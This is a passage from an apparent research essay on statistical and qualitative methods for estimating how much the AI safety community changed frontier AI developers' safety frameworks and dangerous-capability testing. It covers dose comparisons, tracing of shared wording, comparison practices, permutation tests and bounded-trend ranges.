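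The earlier example of ten developers shows what consistency requires. The four tied developers improved by 55 points, the other six by 35, and the average was 43. Let *s* be the part of the 35-point rise that an evaluator credits to the community. The rest of that rise, 35 − *s*, is then the untreated trend, and if both groups share the same trend:

Industry-wide effect = 43 − (35 − *s*) = 8 + *s*

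| Credit claimed at weakly tied developers | Implied untreated trend | Industry-wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 8 |
| 12.5 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 33 |
| −10 (a backlash) | 45 | −2 |

Each point of improvement that the evaluator credits to the community at the six weakly tied companies raises the industry-wide effect by a full point, because it also lowers the estimate of what the four tied companies would have done anyway. Adding government successes to the measured gap therefore understates the effect. A gap of 20 points at four of the ten companies is worth 8 points across the industry, and a spillover of 25 points at the other six is worth 15, for a total of 23. The correct figure is 33, because that total leaves out 10 points of improvement at the tied companies by counting them as part of the untreated trend.

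Critics of the community face the same choice. If the community captured the policies of Britain and California, as a critic might complain, then that critic would be citing poor evidence in using the frameworks at Meta and Microsoft to argue that companies would have written them anyway.

Research on epistemic communities has this difficulty too. Haas writes that the contributors to the special issue compared policymakers in countries where experts were active with policymakers in countries where they were not. But he also describes these networks of experts as channels that carry ideas between countries, and expects governments to influence each other. A country with no active experts of its own may therefore have received their ideas from a neighbour. The contributors also compared policymakers in the same country over time, which avoids the need for an unexposed country but requires some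 way of telling what would have changed there anyway.

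## Ways to estimate influence without an untreated group

The industry-wide effect is the average change in practice minus the untreated trend, and no existing developer shows what that trend was. Researchers can still learn about the effect by comparing companies that received more and less of the community's influence, following particular ideas from one document to another, or looking at practices and periods that the community affected less. None of these methods replaces a control group, but they fail for different reasons, so a result is more credible when several of them support it.

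### Comparing developers by dose and date

When a treatment reaches everyone, some units usually get more of it than others. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, give the example of the 1991 rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. David Card compared states by the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum, because the rise mattered more where that share was high.

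A similar study of AI would compare developers by how many channels of influence reached them, and when. By 2026, Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, joined the Frontier Model Forum and become subject to European law and very probably Californian law, while Alibaba had signed only the Chinese commitments. If testing improved more at the more exposed companies, that would be some evidence of influence, much as death rates that rise with the number of cigarettes smoked are evidence that smoking causes cancer.

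This design estimates the effect of more exposure compared with less. To get the untreated trend, a researcher has to extrapolate to zero exposure, and the result depends on how they score exposure. In World A, the invented example in which the untreated trend is 10 points, the six weakly tied developers received an average spillover of 25. Suppose three of them received 15 and the other three received 35, so that they improved by 25 and 45 points. A researcher who scores these exposure levels as 1 and 3 will conclude that each unit adds 10 points and that the untreated trend is 15. One who scores them as 1 and 2 will conclude that each unit adds 20 points and that the trend is 5. The estimated industry-wide effect is 28 with the first scoring and 38 with the second, while the true effect is 33.

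Companies also choose some of their exposure. Callaway and colleagues show that comparing doses requires "strong" parallel trends, meaning that lightly exposed companies must have changed as heavily exposed ones would have at the lighter dose. Meta may have joined the Forum because it was already more willing to test than Mistral. If so, it would probably have responded more to any given dose. Similar earlier trends at the two companies cannot rule this out, because neither had received any dose yet.

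Dates are of limited use for estimating influence because thirteen weakly tied companies signed the Seoul commitments on the same day, and companies can act before a deadline. xAI rewrote its framework two days before California's SB 53 took effect, so a comparison that starts on 1 January 2026 would treat the rewritten version as the company's normal practice. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) derives limits on how wrong an estimate can be when units act early and trends also differ. Researchers can use the period between a policy's announcement and its start to judge how much early action is plausible. For SB 53, that period would begin no later than the governor's signature.

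### Tracing wording and tests

Content tracing means searching for phrases, thresholds, software or test questions that are too distinctive for two organisations to have invented separately. Researchers have plenty of material to search. METR quotes all twelve company frameworks side by side, Anthropic publishes a dated history of its policy, and the Future of Life Institute lists the tests that each developer reported for its main model.

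| Wording or test | Earlier source | Later user | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous replication and adaptation" | ARC Evals | Magic's framework | None that is likely |
| "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" | Amazon's framework | "Critical" is a common label for severe risks |
| "Tracked" capabilities, with risk levels up to "critical" | OpenAI's framework | Microsoft's framework | Cybersecurity teams have long used similar levels |
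| WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge | Center for AI Safety | xAI's report on Grok 4.1 | None for the questions themselves, but anyone can use them |
| CyBench hacking challenges | Academic researchers | xAI's report on Grok 4.1, and Anthropic | Both companies could have taken them directly from the researchers |

Magic's phrase is the best evidence of transmission in the table. ARC Evals used exactly the same words for a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and a company writing about the danger independently could have described it in many other ways. CyBench is weak evidence, because its presence at both Anthropic and xAI does not mean either influenced the other.

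Even perfect evidence of copying doesn't show that the source was necessary. Microsoft might have written a framework with its own labels if OpenAI's had not existed. A company can also use a test without adopting its purpose, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory may have done with Inspect. Content tracing also misses influence that leaves no distinctive wording, such as a conversation that persuades a manager to delay a release.

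The direction of copying has also become harder to establish. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Companies now revise their frameworks to match those laws, so wording that two companies share in 2026 may come from a statute.

What companies didn't borrow can also help show where their frameworks came from. If they had taken them from nuclear power or aviation, the frameworks should draw on those industries' writing on risk management. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an Oxford comparison which found that the frameworks generally do not refer to that literature. This is evidence against older industries being the main source, but it doesn't show what companies would have borrowed if METR had offered them nothing.

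### Practices the community did not promote

Another approach is to measure how widely the same companies adopted a practice that the safety community did little to promote. A good candidate is content provenance, which means attaching a record of origin to an image, video or recording so that people can find out whether AI made it. Many companies follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021 out of concern about misleading media.

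Wang and colleagues found that the eight companies with audio or visual models scored an average of 83.9% on provenance, higher than the average for any other White House commitment. Six of the eight sat on C2PA's steering committee, and all six scored 100%. Apple, which was not a member, scored zero. Only five of the study's 16 companies had reported safety evaluations. AI companies can evidently adopt a voluntary practice widely without much help from the safety community, which makes it more believable that testing would have grown substantially without that community.

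Provenance would be most useful if it responded to everything that affected dangerous-capability testing except the community. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023) show in *Forecasted Treatment Effects* that an outcome like this can be used to remove the effect of a sudden shock that hit every unit at once. ChatGPT's release was such a shock because it made companies and governments pay more attention to both fake images and dangerous advice.

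But companies have stronger reasons of their own to adopt provenance than to test for biological weapons. Convincing fakes annoy a platform's users and advertisers, whereas weapons testing mainly protects people who are not customers. So provenance probably spread faster than testing would have without the safety community. Governments also asked for provenance directly, in the White House commitments and in Chinese labelling rules. The safety community has given it some attention too, since the Future of Life Institute includes watermarking in its index.

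The choice of practice also makes a large difference. Paying outsiders who report security flaws is an ordinary cybersecurity practice that began well before the current concern about AI, and companies averaged only 34.4% on it. A researcher who chose this practice would infer a much flatter untreated trend than one who chose provenance.

These scores also depend on what companies disclose. Eleven of the twelve frameworks promise to protect model weights, the files someone would have to copy to steal a model, yet the average score for weight security was 17%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep such measures secret for good reasons. The scores also describe a single date. A proper comparison would subtract the change in provenance scores from the change in testing scores, which would require the same indicators from before 2023.

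### Watching what happens when pressure falls

If outside pressure sustained a practice, the practice may weaken when the pressure falls. The British and American governments emphasized AI safety less after early 2025, and leading companies then weakened some of their most demanding promises. A researcher could check whether developers with weak ties to the AI safety community did the same.

The clearest retreat is from pledges to pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".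 The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also weakened their pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and so did Meta. Meta had written in version 1.1 of its framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. So at least one developer with weak ties to the AI safety community moved in the same direction as the leaders. Four others, Microsoft, G42, NVIDIA and Magic, also had conditions for halting development in December 2025, but xAI did not. Later versions of the four companies' frameworks would show whether they kept those conditions.

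Meta may have retreated because Anthropic did, which would suggest that Anthropic's pledge had helped to keep Meta's in place. But all four companies faced the same competition, and each could have reached the same decision separately. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's revised framework was already in METR's December 2025 comparison, so OpenAI changed course before Anthropic. ARC Evals' original 2023 proposal also contained an exception for dangerous competitors, though with stricter conditions, so it would be a mistake to code every competitor clause as a loss of the community's influence.

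Testing did not fall along with the pledges. Meta's newer framework adds loss of control to the risks it covers, and Meta's overall grade in the index rose from D to D+ between winter 2025 and summer 2026. Over the same period, xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Z.ai from D to D-. But these overall grades are a poor measure of testing because they also cover things like whistleblowing and harm to users, and the institute added two indicators between the editions.

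The main weakness of this design is that influence can outlast the pressure that produced it. A company that has hired a biology testing team may keep it after ministers lose interest. California's law and the EU's duties also took effect after the change in government emphasis, so some pressure on many companies rose as other pressure fell. A clear drop in testing at weakly tied companies would suggest that they had depended on outside pressure. Continued testing could mean that they never needed that pressure, or that testing had already become a legal requirement or a habit.

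### Testing explanations against documents

Process tracing examines a single case in detail. The researcher writes down what each explanation predicts about dates, drafts and wording, then checks which predictions fit the evidence. Public documents can support a first attempt, and interviews can fill some of the gaps. This method can show how a developer came to adopt a practice, but it doesn't estimate average influence across the industry.

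Microsoft attributes its February 2025 safety framework to the Seoul commitments, but the company may instead have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which would have required something similar anyway. The framework is a good test case because the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | Expected if Seoul was the main cause | Expected if the EU Act was the main cause | What happened |
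|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | By the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 | Close to the start of the EU duties on 2 August 2025 | February 2025 |
| Computing power that triggers an assessment | No particular figure | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order |
| Stated origin | Seoul | The AI Act | Seoul |

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, then judges that this combination of evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if Seoul was the main cause and a 5% chance if the Act was. The odds become 12 to 1 in favour of Seoul, a probability of about 92%. The 60% and 5% are guesses, but Seoul would remain the better explanation under most reasonable alternatives.

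The result covers only the cause of the February framework. Microsoft later signed the EU's code, which requires a framework, so it would probably have written one by August 2025 even without Seoul. If the EU would have required frameworks without the safety community, Seoul brought Microsoft's forward by about six months. If the community was also necessary for the EU's requirement, its effect on Microsoft was much larger, and process tracing would have to continue into the history of the European law, where the evidence is weaker.

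Interviews could improve on this. Staff who worked on Microsoft's framework would know whether a draft existed before May 2024, and such a draft would be strong evidence that Microsoft had its own plans. Researchers should ask for dated documents as well as recollections, because company staff, officials and non-profits all have reasons to remember their own role favorably. They should also choose cases before knowing the outcomes, because a collection of cases in which influence is easy to find will overstate how common it is.

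### Forecasting from earlier practice and other industries

The most direct way to estimate the untreated trend is to forecast it from what companies did before the treatment. The method of Botosaru and colleagues forecasts each unit's outcome from its own history, so it needs no control group, and then averages the differences between the forecast and actual outcomes. A straight-line forecast can use as few as two earlier observations. Researchers can check the method by pretending that the treatment began earlier than it did. If the method then finds an effect, something is wrong with the forecasts.

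For AI, a forecast from past practice would give a simple but probably misleading answer. Hardly any developer published tests for biological weapons or serious cyberattacks before 2023, so a forecast from those years would be close to zero, and the community would get credit for almost everything that followed. But ChatGPT's release and the rapid improvement in models would have changed practice anyway, and nobody could have forecast their effect from testing records in 2021. Botosaru and colleagues say that their basic method does not work when an unpredictable shock hits everyone after the treatment begins.

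The record of earlier practice is also short. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all started in 2023, so they have no earlier practice to extrapolate from. DeepMind and OpenAI have among the longest relevant histories, but they had ties to the community from early on. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and a few others remain, but none of them had a model before 2023 that would justify the tests they might run now.

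Other industries give a rough idea of what companies do once a technology becomes dangerous. Makers of synthetic DNA are a useful comparison because their customers could also harm the public. In 2009 several of them formed a consortium and agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although no law required it. This suggests that AI developers might eventually have adopted some tests for misuse without the AI safety community. However, biosecurity experts and governments were urging the DNA companies to act, so those companies also had something like a safety community.

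A researcher could record how long each of many industries took to adopt voluntary tests after people recognised a danger. These times would probably vary widely. They could help set a plausible range for AI, but choosing one industry as the model would mostly reflect the researcher's view of which industry AI resembles.

### What so few developers can show

Designs that compare companies have a further problem because there are few companies to compare, and standard statistical tests become unreliable when only a few units receive a treatment. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, ran simulations with no true effect and 100 control units. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 15% of the time with five treated units and 22% with three.

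A permutation test avoids that problem. With four tied developers among ten, there are 210 ways to choose which four to call "tied". The researcher calculates the gap for every grouping and counts how many groupings produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If only the real grouping does, the one-sided p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005, which is the lowest possible value. The table applies this test to the risk assessment grades in the *AI Safety Index*.

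| Comparison | Tied developers | Possible groupings | Groupings with at least as large a gap | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible result with ten developers | 4 of 10 | 210 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Grades in 2026 | 3 of 9 | 84 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Published frameworks in 2026 | 3 of 9 | 84 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Change in grades, 2025 to 2026 | 3 of 7 | 35 | 19 | 0.54 |

The 2026 grades are very unlikely to line up so neatly with ties by chance. The gap in published frameworks is 67 percentage points, but more than a tenth of all groupings would match it. There is no sign that the change in grades differs between the groups.

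These p-values would be exact only if a lottery had assigned the ties. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) still recommends the test as a benchmark, because if the result would not be convincing even with random assignment, the data alone provide little evidence. Permutation tests also perform badly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the rest, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022). That is a concern here because the tied developers have had some of the most capable models. Comparing only similar companies would be fairer but much less precise. The index has five American-owned developers, three of them tied, and there are only ten ways to choose three from five, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

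A very small p-value would not remove contamination either, since the invented Worlds A and B have identical scores and therefore identical p-values.

Counting each signatory of a summit agreement as a separate test of the summit would greatly overstate the evidence. The Seoul commitments eventually had twenty signatories, but there was only one Seoul summit. Other events in the same months, such as the release of a new generation of models, could have affected all twenty companies. Scoring each company every month would measure the change more precisely, but it would not add another summit. To learn about summits in general, researchers need data from more of them, preferably ones that reached different companies at different times.

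### A feasible study

A small team could combine these designs using mostly public documents. It would score twelve developers: the nine in the 2026 index plus Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. For each half-year from 2021 to 2026, it would record whether the developer had done the following:

- reported results from a biological or chemical weapons test
- reported results from a cyberattack test
- tested a version of the model that rarely refuses requests
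- published a framework with capability thresholds

The team would also score content provenance and payments for reported security flaws as comparison practices. Scoring six outcomes for twelve developers over twelve half-years would produce at most 864 scores, and fewer because some companies are new. Wang and colleagues produced 480, so this workload is realistic. Two people should score each item independently, using documents that were public at the time. They should also record whether a company linked each test to a decision about risk, so that readers can include or exclude cases like Z.ai's CyberGym result.

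The team should start from 2021 and 2022, before the first company framework. For companies that began later, it should start from their first major model and report results with and without those companies. It should enter each law or agreement twice, on the date it was announced and on the date it took effect. Dated versions of each framework would let the team record promises that companies removed as well as those they added.

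Tagawa recommends deciding how to measure exposure before analysing outcomes, and suggests grouping exposure into a few levels. For AI developers, the levels might look like this.

| Exposure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | No framework to copy and no request for one | Alibaba in 2022 |
| Low | Public documents, or a commitment without thresholds | DeepSeek from December 2024 |
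| Medium | A signed commitment or a law that asks for thresholds | Mistral from May 2024 |
| High | The same, plus regular work with strongly tied developers | Meta from May 2024 |

The team should repeat the analysis with other measures. Butts describes several that the team could adapt, such as counting the sources of influence near a unit or giving closer sources more weight. If the conclusion changes with the measure, the team should tell readers.

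The team would then test the explanations for particular cases through about 20 interviews, across both companies that adopted frameworks and companies that did not. It should publish its predictions before the interviews begin.

The main result should be a range. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out Charles Manski and John Pepper's approach, which replaces the assumption that two trends are equal with the assumption that they differ by no more than a stated amount. Suppose the ten developers in the earlier example improved by an average of 43 points, and the comparison practices suggest an untreated trend of about 20. The estimated influence would then be about 23 points, plus or minus the stated amount.

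| Largest error allowed in the trend | Untreated trend | Industry-wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 to 30 | 13 to 33 |
| 15 | 5 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| 25 | −5 to 45 | −2 to 48 |

The conclusion that the community increased testing holds unless the trend estimate is at least 23 points too low. Readers can judge whether an error that large is plausible, instead of having to accept or reject a single figure.

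Choosing the limit is the hardest part. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a related method by Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth. It extends the earlier difference between groups in a straight line, then allows departures from that line up to a chosen size. Researchers often use earlier data to choose that size, but for AI testing this would make the limit too small, because almost nothing changed before 2023 and a great deal did afterwards. The team should justify its limits using the comparison practices, other industries and the interviews. For example, if an interview revealed a 2023 Microsoft draft written without any influence from the safety community, the team should raise its estimate of the untreated trend.
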